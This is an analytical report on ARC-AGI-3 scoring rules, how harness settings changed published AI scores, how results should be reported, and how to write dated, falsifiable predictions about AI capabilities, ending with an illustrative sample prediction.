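If the median person needs 20 moves to finish a level and the AI needs 40, the ratio is a half and the AI's score for the level is 25%. Later levels count for more, so if this is the third of six levels, it is worth 3/21 of the game's total, or 14.3 points out of 100, and the AI would get 3.6 of them.

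An AI might also find a trick that finishes the level in two moves. The ratio would be 10, which squares to 100, and that one level would outweigh the rest of the game. ARC Prize therefore caps each level's score. It first set the cap at 1, but a player who easily beat the reference on all but one level could then never reach 100%. It raised the cap to 1.15 so fast levels can partly make up for a slow one. The score for a whole game still can't go above 100%.

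ARC Prize has published two versions of the cap, and the difference matters near the top of the scale. The documentation caps a level's score at 1.15. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can earn up to 1.32. Suppose a model plays a six-level game, easily beats the median on the first five levels, and takes 40 moves on the last, where the median is 20. It scores about 89% under the documentation's rule and 100% under the paper's formula. A model can therefore get a perfect score without matching people on every level.

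Only actions that change the game count as moves, so thinking and tool calls don't. People could also think for as long as they liked between key presses, within their time limit, and nobody could have counted their thoughts. Moves can be counted for both people and programs, and a low count shows that a player learned a lot from little exploration. The drawback is that a model with a programming tool could rehearse without adding to its move count, so a tester who allows tools should expect lower counts for that reason alone.

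The cut-off at five times the median can also do more harm than ARC Prize suggests. *ARC-AGI-3* calls its effect negligible, since a level that slow would earn less than 4% anyway. But players have to finish the levels in order. Suppose a model takes six times the median on level 2 of a six-level game, then understands the rules and matches the median from then on. It would score about 91% if it could carry on, but about 5% if the run ended on level 2. People had no limit on moves, so they could keep playing after a slow start.

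### The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6's score

In July 2026, ARC Prize published an official score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation's analysis of the run showed that the model nearly always worked out how a game worked but then couldn't turn what it had learned into a plan. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto found this odd and guessed that reaching 50% would depend more on a better harness than on a smarter model.

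On 29 July, OpenAI published an explanation that largely supported him. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning, including any plans, after every move. From then on, the model could see only a record of its moves and some brief notes.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 screens would fit. Level 6 of the public game vc33 takes about 50 moves, so a model playing as efficiently as people would no longer have the start of the level in its history by the time it finished.

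OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. With both on, GPT-5.6's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored, and put GPT-5.6 ahead. But ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If its score with the two settings fell in the same proportion, it would get about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. Even without this rough estimate, the two published scores don't show which model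 was better, because they come from different sets of games.

OpenAI also estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on this measure. Alberto's claim that people reliably score above 90% is an easy mistake to make after reading that "humans score 100%". By that 48% estimate, GPT-5.6 was about ten points behind the average tester on the public games with access to its earlier reasoning and about 35 points behind without it.

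François Chollet replied that harnesses were still not allowed if they were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if OpenAI hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer could use them. He accepted that different companies' models would then run under different settings, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

### NVIDIA's 100% with Claude Opus 5

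In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5 and a system called Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), which it had first used in a seven-day run to speed up software for graphics cards. AVO keeps a lasting record of what it has tried, and a supervisor program watches for repeated failures and can redirect the main agent. For the games, the system gave Opus a text version of each screen and a list of available actions, without explaining the rules or goals.

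Opus completed all 183 levels of the public games in 6,624 moves. In the post's subtitle, NVIDIA presents this as a rise from a "30% model baseline" to 100%. That baseline is the 30.16% reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) for the semi-private games. NVIDIA warns further down that the two runs also used different reasoning settings and very different software, so the 70-point gap doesn't measure what AVO contributed.

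A better comparison is with VISTA, the harness for visual games, which had already completed the same 183 levels with the same model in 7,542 moves. AVO needed about 12% fewer moves, but NVIDIA can't say which of the many differences between the systems was responsible.

NVIDIA had also borrowed parts of VISTA's design for connecting a model to these games. That probably makes AVO's setup ineligible for the official leaderboard under Chollet's rule, even though most of AVO has nothing to do with games. The result is good evidence that Opus 5 could play unfamiliar games well with enough support, but weak evidence of how it would do on the semi-private games, which NVIDIA didn't test.

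### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

By September, ARC Prize had taken up part of OpenAI's argument. It tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two ways. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize published scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort, including these four:

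| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% were measured at different effort settings. When the settings match, the adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Scores with the adapter hardly depend on effort, so the 99.9% may be partly a lucky result among several runs that all scored close to 98%.

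TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none". That score is hard to explain if the adapter helps only by preserving private reasoning, because there should be little to preserve at that setting. The adapter also keeps a fuller history of the game, which may matter just as much. A tester could find out by turning on the two features one at a time.

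ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That result must come from play with the adapter, because a model that did so well in the standard harness would have scored far above 62.7%.

ARC Prize also gave examples of the logical shorthand that Astra invented to track the games. In a game called s5i5, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". According to the foundation, this records the level, which way a central hub is facing, and the lengths of the moving parts. Astra also listed which control performed each operation, so it could plan a series of moves in its notation and then look up the right buttons.

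Gary Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, took this as vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But he also wrote that the key question is how robust the ability is, and the games can't settle that. Their rules never change and involve no chance, so a short list of logical rules suits them very well.

OpenAI announced Astra's 99.9% score in *GPT-6 Astra*, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6's 7.8%. TNW admits that its launch coverage did the same. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. ARC Prize's results page makes the same mistake easy by listing 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in one column.

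However, the harness alone doesn't explain Astra's progress, because Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 under both sets of conditions. In the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher. With reasoning kept and histories compacted, GPT-5.6 scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder ones.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize confirmed, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about 20% less than for GPT-6 Astra. TecStudio also reports complaints that the model stops during long tasks to ask strange questions and sometimes repeats steps in a loop. It scored 53 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-6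 Astra. The complaints came from people using the model for other work and with other software, so they don't contradict the 100%, but they do show that a perfect score in one harness is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

### Whether everyone should use the same harness

ARC Prize uses a common harness to measure the model rather than the human ingenuity that went into the software around it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a future AGI won't need outside help designed for each task. It also predicts that AI companies will build the best general ideas from harnesses into their own products. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, started as a technique researchers applied to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1.

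OpenAI answers that a benchmark score always reflects choices about settings, software and prompts as well as the model. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them in a state customers rarely see. OpenAI gains from this argument, and it also recommends using its own interface. But the participants in ARC Prize's trials kept their reasoning between moves, and a test that compares models with people should let models do the same.

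A shared harness may still give some models an advantage. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to GPT-5.6 through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, the same harness would have given Claude a better memory than GPT.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because ARC Prize expected companies to build in general features like retained reasoning and compaction. The harder cases are harnesses like AVO, which combine general software with some knowledge of the test.

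A reasonable rule for easy tasks is that the harness shouldn't take away anything that all the human participants had, or add anything that none of them had. This rule allows the AI to remember its own reasoning and to use compaction, since people also forget the details of early moves and keep the gist. It excludes programming tools, which no participant had, and a supervisor that steps in when the player is stuck, since the staff at the testing centre didn't do that for anyone. A tester can still allow such help, but the result then measures the whole system and shouldn't appear beside a human score as if the conditions were equal.

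Comparisons between models benefit from running both kinds of harness, as ARC Prize now does. A small gap between the two scores suggests that they mostly reflect the model, while a gap as large as Astra's suggests that they depend heavily on the harness.

### How to report the result

Anyone who publishes a score should give enough detail for a reader to find the matching score for another model. The table shows a suitable format, filled in for Astra's best run.

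| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and setting | GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort |
| Date published | 3 September 2026 |
| Tasks | ARC-AGI-3, 55 semi-private games |
| Harness | Provider adapter, which keeps reasoning and compacts long histories |
| Built for this test? | No, it uses features open to any developer |
| Tools supplied | None, under ARC Prize's published rules |
| Cut-off | Five times the median person's moves on each level, under the same rules |
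| Score and cost | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Other settings tried | 96.7% to 98.6% among those listed above |
| Same setting, standard harness | 54.8% for $40,705 |
| Average person's score on the same games | Not published |

A good report would also include the share of levels completed and the number of times the tester ran each setting. The entry for people matters because the 48% estimate covers only the public games, so it can't be compared with a score from the semi-private ones.

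Testers should also explain any change to a published score. According to TNW, the draft of OpenAI's announcement that journalists received gave Astra's score as 98.6%, and the live version gave 99.99%. The 98.6% figure matches the maximum-effort run in ARC Prize's table, so OpenAI may simply have switched to reporting a different run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise one.

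## Writing the prediction down before the test

Someone who interprets a result only after seeing it can make almost any score fit what they already believed. A skeptic, for example, can take a failure as proof that the model can't reason, and dismiss a pass because the test was too easy or the developer trained for it. A fixed prediction guards against this. It is a dated forecast in which the author sets the tasks, conditions and pass mark before anyone runs the test.

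### Claims that a test can refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. "The best models will fail some simple task" isn't falsifiable. One failure would prove it, but no finite number of passes could refute it, because the models might still fail the next task. "No model will solve more than 20 of these 40 tasks by the end of June" is falsifiable, because a single model that solves 21 of them by then would refute it.

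A test can refute the claim that a model can do anything a person can, but no test can prove it. Shane Legg's time limit on the search for counterexamples partly solves this problem. The prediction that a particular team will find no counterexamples in two months can be shown to be either true or false by the end of that time.

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argued that many claims that language models have derived new science or shown human-level general intelligence don't meet Popper's standard. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't check that a finding is new. Companies keep updating their models, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment. Without a transcript, nobody can tell how much of an idea came from the person writing the prompts. Without a record of failed attempts, or of what the same people could have done without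 AI, a few successes may make a model look better than it is.

Most of these claims are refutable in principle. Finding the same proof in an older paper, for example, would refute the claim that a model discovered it. Mossel's objection is really that outsiders can't get the evidence they need. This matters much more for a minor lemma, or a puzzle whose solution is on the web, than for a famous open problem like the Riemann hypothesis, where mathematicians would have noticed a published proof.

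A test made of new, secret tasks avoids several of these problems. The tester can write the tasks after the models have come out, fix the number of attempts, and publish every transcript. Model updates are harder to deal with, but including at least one model that anyone can download helps, because a downloaded copy stays the same.

### What to settle in advance

A complete prediction covers eight things:

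- The tasks, with their answers and the rules for marking them. The author can keep these secret until the test, as long as readers can later check that nobody changed them.
- The human threshold, meaning how well people did and how many of them had to succeed. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* lists tasks written for a 2016 survey of experts. One is to play a randomly selected computer game "about as well as a human novice" after less than ten minutes of play. This says who the people are and how much practice the system gets, but a judge would still have to decide what "about as well" means.
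- The eligible models. OpenAI announced o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 but didn't release the model until the following April, so a forecast for 2024 has to say whether unreleased models count.
- The conditions, such as memory, tools, attempts and spending. The AI Impacts task lets the system train on other games, which heads off an obvious argument.
- The date of the test, and the latest release date for a model to qualify.
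- The probability that the author gives the prediction. Nobody can score "models will probably fail".
- The judge, and what evidence the judge will accept. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, one condition is a score above 80% on every part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and the offer says that a public document has to report it.
- What each outcome would mean. A commenter on Rafael Harth's essay did this well. He expected that within three to five years AI would succeed at 70% of software tasks that take good engineers eight hours. If it didn't, he would expect AGI to arrive later than he had thought.

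Authors can commit to secret tasks by publishing a hash, a digital fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from any file. SHA-256, a widely used hash calculation, turns "hello" into 64 characters that start with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 that start with 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, so an author can publish the fingerprint in March and the tasks in September, and readers can repeat the calculation to check that the file is the same. The file should also contain a long line of random characters, because otherwise someone who guessed the contents of a short file could confirm the guess by hashing it.

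A dishonest forecaster could still seal ten different predictions and reveal only the one that came true. To rule this out, authors should publish the prediction and seal only the tasks.

### Two prediction markets on simple text tasks

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events. The price of a bet shows how likely traders think an event is, and the person who wrote the question usually judges the outcome. Two of its questions, by the same author, were about almost exactly the subject of this report. *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve* ran to the end of 2024, and *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* runs to the end of 2026.

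The rules are nearly identical. A task counts if a person can learn it in under 15 minutes and solve it with pen and paper, without special knowledge. People get an hour of training from an expert. A language model gets the best prompt anyone can write, but it can't use a code interpreter or the internet. At least tens of thousands of people must have access to the model. The answer is YES if there is a known task "that most humans can solve, but no LLM can", and NO if it becomes clear that at least one LLM released that year "is able to solve any task that most humans can solve".

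These two conditions don't cover every case. Suppose one model fails only at Sudoku and another fails only at long multiplication. At least one model can do any given task, so the answer isn't YES, but neither model can do them all, so it isn't NO either. The NO condition also has the problem described above, because no finite search can show that a model can do every task of this kind.

In the comments on the first question, its author described his ideal test of what people can do. Experts would train each person in a sample for an hour. Each person would then get five problems, with 15 minutes for each, and pass by solving three. The task would count if at least half passed. He added that he didn't expect anyone to run such a study, so in practice the human threshold was whatever the traders found plausible.

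He wanted models to meet the same standard of three out of five, which is very lenient when people can keep trying new prompts. A model that solves 40% of problems has about a 32% chance of getting at least three out of five right. If people try ten prompts, each on five new problems, the chance that at least one passes is about 98%.

One trader objected that getting three out of five right isn't what people normally mean by being able to do something. His company had tried using a language model to interpret date ranges. The model was right at most about 80% of the time, and the company needed 99%. The author had already suggested that the task could include a stricter standard, such as solving ten out of ten easy Sudokus. But that lets anyone make the task harder until models fail. If people solve 99% of easy Sudokus and a model solves 90%, the model easily meets the three-out-of-five standard.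 But people would solve ten in a row about 90% of the time, and the model about 35%.

The author had also bet on NO, which made one trader reluctant to take part. The bets were in play money, so the author had little to gain by judging unfairly, but a judge still shouldn't have a stake in the result.

Before the first question closed, traders put the chance of YES at 95%, and the evidence supports that estimate. At the end of 2024, the models on sale did far worse than o3 on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles can be written out as rows of digits. Most people could probably have solved 60% of the puzzles after an hour of training. If OpenAI had released o3 that December, the answer would have been much less clear.

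The second question closes at the end of this month. Manifold had it at 64% in September 2025, down from 66% earlier. That estimate is now a poor guide because it came before GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and nearly all of the other results from 2026. For a clear YES, someone would have to find a type of text puzzle that most people can learn in an hour and that every widely available model fails, even with the best prompt and no tools. Models might have such a weakness that no one has found.

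### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability forecast. The scorer writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts it from the forecast, and squares the difference. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one.

If the answer to the second question is YES, the 64% forecast scores (0.64 − 1)², or 0.13. If it is NO, it scores (0.64 − 0)², or 0.41. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the 64% forecast does 0.12 better when it is right and 0.16 worse when it is wrong. A more confident forecast risks a worse score. The 95% price on the first question would score less than 0.01 if right and 0.90 if wrong.

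Under this formula, people can expect the best (lowest) score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose someone thinks the chance is 64% but announces 90% to sound decisive. They score 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so by their own estimate they can expect to average about 0.30. Announcing 64% would lower that expected average to about 0.23.

A single score provides very little information about a forecaster's skill, because even a careful forecaster's 64% predictions will often be wrong. The average score over several dozen predictions is much more informative.

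### How earlier predictions turned out

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes by June 2025. They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the prompts, one of ten images got every detail right. Three months later, he announced that he had already won with images from Google's Imagen. Readers and a team of professional data labellers disagreed, so he agreed to wait. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced images good enough for him to win.

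The terms were strict enough to show that his first announcement was premature, and they eventually settled the bet. But the prompts had been public for three years, and Gary Marcus argued that public examples developers can train on are not a great test of broad ability. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on these prompts, but a sealed second set would have answered his objection.

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily. Because LeCun had said "never", one capable model was enough to refute him, though his defenders could say that the test wasn't fair because GPT-4 had also learned from images. Transcripts of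 the interview also put the explanation on the web, so a later model could have learned the answer from them.

A commenter suggested that reasoning in many dependent steps might be mostly a single trick, so models that had learned it would soon be able to do far more steps. Harth replied in February 2025 that events might mostly confirm or refute this view in as little as two to three years, between February 2027 and February 2028. The question is still open. Models have improved very quickly since then, but that fits both the commenter's view and a different possibility that Harth said worried him, in which this kind of reasoning improves quickly but not exponentially.

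A number in his essay could help to separate them. He wrote that if there is a single trick, models might go from about four steps to 1,000 within two years. He could have turned this into a fixed prediction by sealing puzzles with 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 dependent steps and saying how many steps models would manage each year. The shorter puzzles could be easy tasks, but the longest wouldn't be, because people couldn't do them in minutes.

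On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which also remains open. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-caliber discoveries. By their count, four are tasks one might expect an ordinary adult to do, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what people can do. Brundage needs AI to do at least two of the four hardest tasks, even if it does all the others.

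If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus picks. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks. At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the money would need to be about 91% sure of winning. But each man has promised to donate his amount whatever happens, so the bet mainly decides who chooses the charities. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Brundage only a 17% chance in January 2025 and 14.5% that November. Those forecasts are too old to be a good guide now.

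The 2026 results help Brundage, but they don't settle any of the tasks by themselves. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3, but those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Another task is to make a Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human involvement. The judges may have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a scientific discovery, and how much people contributed to it.

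The judges have a lot of discretion. They can count a task as done if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built a system for it. Readers of the announcement pointed out that Marcus and Brundage didn't say how often a system had to succeed, so someone could pick out one legal brief that happened to contain no invented cases. They also noted that 10,000 lines of bug-free code could be fairly easy or extremely hard to write, depending on the program and the language.

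The two men later clarified and softened the task of turning published proofs into a form a computer can check. It originally covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that need only limited extra reading to connect to them. The pass mark is still strict, because the AI has to succeed on all 20 of 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics. A system that succeeds on 95% of papers would have only about a 36% chance of passing.

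### Predictions of failure that held

Some people who predicted that AI would fail were right. The AI researcher Richard Ngo forecast that before 2026, models would beat any human at any computer task that a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. Traders bet on his forecast in Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, and the question's author declared the answer NO in January 2026. At one point the traders had put his chances at 14%, a forecast that scores 0.02.

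The word "any" made the forecast much easier for sceptics to defeat, because they needed only one convincing counterexample and the author invited people to suggest them. As one trader pointed out, scores on sets of short tasks measure how models do on average, while this question depended on the task they did worst. Given this result, models could still be better than office workers at most ten-minute tasks. The author didn't bet on the question because he knew the answer would depend on his own judgement.

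Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* (2025) had clearer terms. The foundation had to announce a new benchmark by the end of 2025, and the best AI result in the next three months had to be less than half of the human target. ARC-AGI-2 came out that March. The question's creator then had to choose the human target and used the 60% average that TechCrunch had reported, so AI had to stay below 30%. In April 2025, the market probability of success was 82%.

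The benchmark easily met those terms. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* compares o3's score with the same 60% average for people. The foundation has published several human scores for ARC-AGI-2, ranging from 60% to 100%, but AI was so far behind that using any of them would have led to the same conclusion. When the result is likely to be close, the author needs to choose which human score to use before the test begins.

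The three-month limit mattered. Soon after the launch, one trader guessed that AI would reach 50% by the end of the year, and another offered to bet against him at about even odds. Poetiq's software reached 54% in December, so a correct three-month prediction of failure would have been wrong if it had covered nine months.

ARC Prize's contests show the same thing over a longer period. The foundation set the grand prize threshold at 85%, and *ARC-AGI-3* records that nobody claimed the prize in 2024 or 2025. The winner of the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%. A yearly prediction that no entry would reach the threshold would therefore have been right in 2024 and 2025 but wrong in 2026.

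### When a prediction fails

Critics accuse people of moving the goalposts when they predict that AI can't do something and then, once it can, say that the real test is something else. A reader accused Marcus of this in 2025. Marcus had once used a simple deduction to show the limits of GPT-2, an early language model: if everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives in Springfield, what follows? Later models handled it easily. Marcus replied that well-known examples are poor tests because models can train on them. He had a point, but the same objection applied when the models failed, and it would have been more convincing if he had said in advance that a pass wouldn't count.

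ARC Prize expects to replace its tests as AI improves. *ARC-AGI-3* says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a near-perfect score wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that people could be confident it hadn't as long as the test remained unsolved.

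A test can reasonably count against AGI but not in favour of it, if its designers say so beforehand. Donkers said so months before Astra's result, but other statements by the foundation were easier to misread. ARC's central claim was that AGI hasn't arrived, because people can solve these problems and AI can't. Greg Kamradt told Push to Talk that evidence could prove this claim wrong. When ARC Prize released its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

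Astra refuted the first part of Kamradt's statement, that AI can't do these problems. The second part, that AGI hasn't arrived, may still be true, but the games no longer support it. ARC Prize now defends it by pointing to what the games leave out, such as open-ended goals. That argument is reasonable but new, so the fairest version of the complaint about goalposts is that ARC Prize now uses different evidence for the same conclusion.

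The foundation did at least define success in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* says that an AI beats the benchmark when it matches or exceeds human efficiency in moves, averaged across all of the private games, none of which it has seen before. GPT-6.2 scored 100% on the semi-private games, the only ones of these on which the foundation tests commercial models. The best contest entry on the fully private games scored 72.56%. A strict reader could say that nobody has beaten the benchmark yet, though it would be odd to put much weight on that given GPT-6.2's score.

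Donkers also forecast, as his personal view, that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would master the games, and that a big AI company wouldn't do it just by spending more money and computing power. Within about six months, a big AI company had the near-perfect score. Donkers could say that spending wasn't the reason, or that Astra's way of working is new enough to count as a new paradigm. He didn't define the term, so it is hard to say how wrong he was. A better forecast would have been "no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will score above 50% by the end of 2026", with a probability.

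Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes another way to replace a test that models have mastered, using mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Scores can rise for a long time, and a program can check the solutions. But these problems provide no comparison with ordinary people, so they can't replace a test of whether AI reasons as well as ordinary people do.

An author whose prediction fails should say so where they published it and give the score. They can throw out the result for a reason they listed beforehand, such as leaked tasks, but they shouldn't look for new reasons afterward. A failed prediction doesn't identify which assumption was wrong. The model may have the ability after all, or the tasks may not have required it. Matched variants can help decide between these explanations, but the author should count the prediction as failed in the meantime.

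The designer can then write a harder test, as long as the old prediction stays on the record. Suppose a designer writes three tests in succession, each time predicting an 80% chance that no model will pass within a year, and models pass all three within months. If 80% had been right each time and the results were independent, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Each test may have been sensible by itself, but the designer should probably be much less confident about the fourth.

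### A sample prediction

The prediction below is complete except for its fingerprint and the judge's name, and all its numbers are made up. It is about puzzles in which a rule changes without warning, because the rules in ARC-AGI-3 never change. In an easy example, a referee accepts 4, rejects 7, accepts 10 and rejects 3, then rejects 6, accepts 9, rejects 2 and accepts 5. The referee accepts only even numbers at first, and only odd numbers from the fifth on.

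The real puzzles would have 16 numbers and harder rules. The solver has to say where the rule changed and then mark six new numbers under the second rule. A random guess would be right about once in 960 tries.

Given how quickly models have passed earlier tests, this prediction is that they will succeed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | At least one eligible model will average 34 or more right answers on these 40 puzzles. |
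| Published | 1 March 2027 |
| Probability | 75%, for a Brier score of 0.06 if right and 0.56 if wrong |
| Tasks | 40 unpublished puzzles in which the rule changes once, and 40 matched variants in which it doesn't. SHA-256 fingerprint of the file: (64 characters) |
| Human threshold | In a first trial, 20 adults tried each puzzle, and it stayed in only if at least 15 solved it within ten minutes. In a second trial with 100 new adults, people solved 85% of the puzzles they tried, which is equivalent to 34 out of 40. |
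| Eligible models | The most capable model that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba each offer to the public on 1 September 2027 |
| Conditions for people | Written instructions, pen and paper, one attempt per puzzle, and a bonus for each right answer |
| Conditions for models | The same instructions as text, with reasoning allowed but no tools or internet. Each model does the whole set three times, starting afresh for each puzzle, and its score is the average. An answer that costs more than $2 counts as wrong. |
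| Test dates | 1 to 14 September 2027 |
| Judge | A named researcher who has no bet on the result, works for none of the five companies, and has had the file since 1 March |
| Grounds for cancelling | The puzzles leak before the test, or the judge finds more than four with a second defensible answer. If there are four or fewer, the judge drops them and the pass mark becomes 85% of the rest. |
| If the best model averages 34 or more | The prediction was right. The author will stop giving unannounced rule changes as an example of something that people handle better than AI. |
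| If it averages from 20 to just under 34 | The prediction was wrong. If the model does much better on the matched variants, the author will conclude that the change of rule is what causes the trouble. |
| If it averages less than 20 | The prediction was badly wrong. The author will give at most a 50% chance to the same prediction for new puzzles in 2028. |
| Publication of results | By 30 September 2027, with the puzzles, all transcripts and every person's answers, whatever the outcome |
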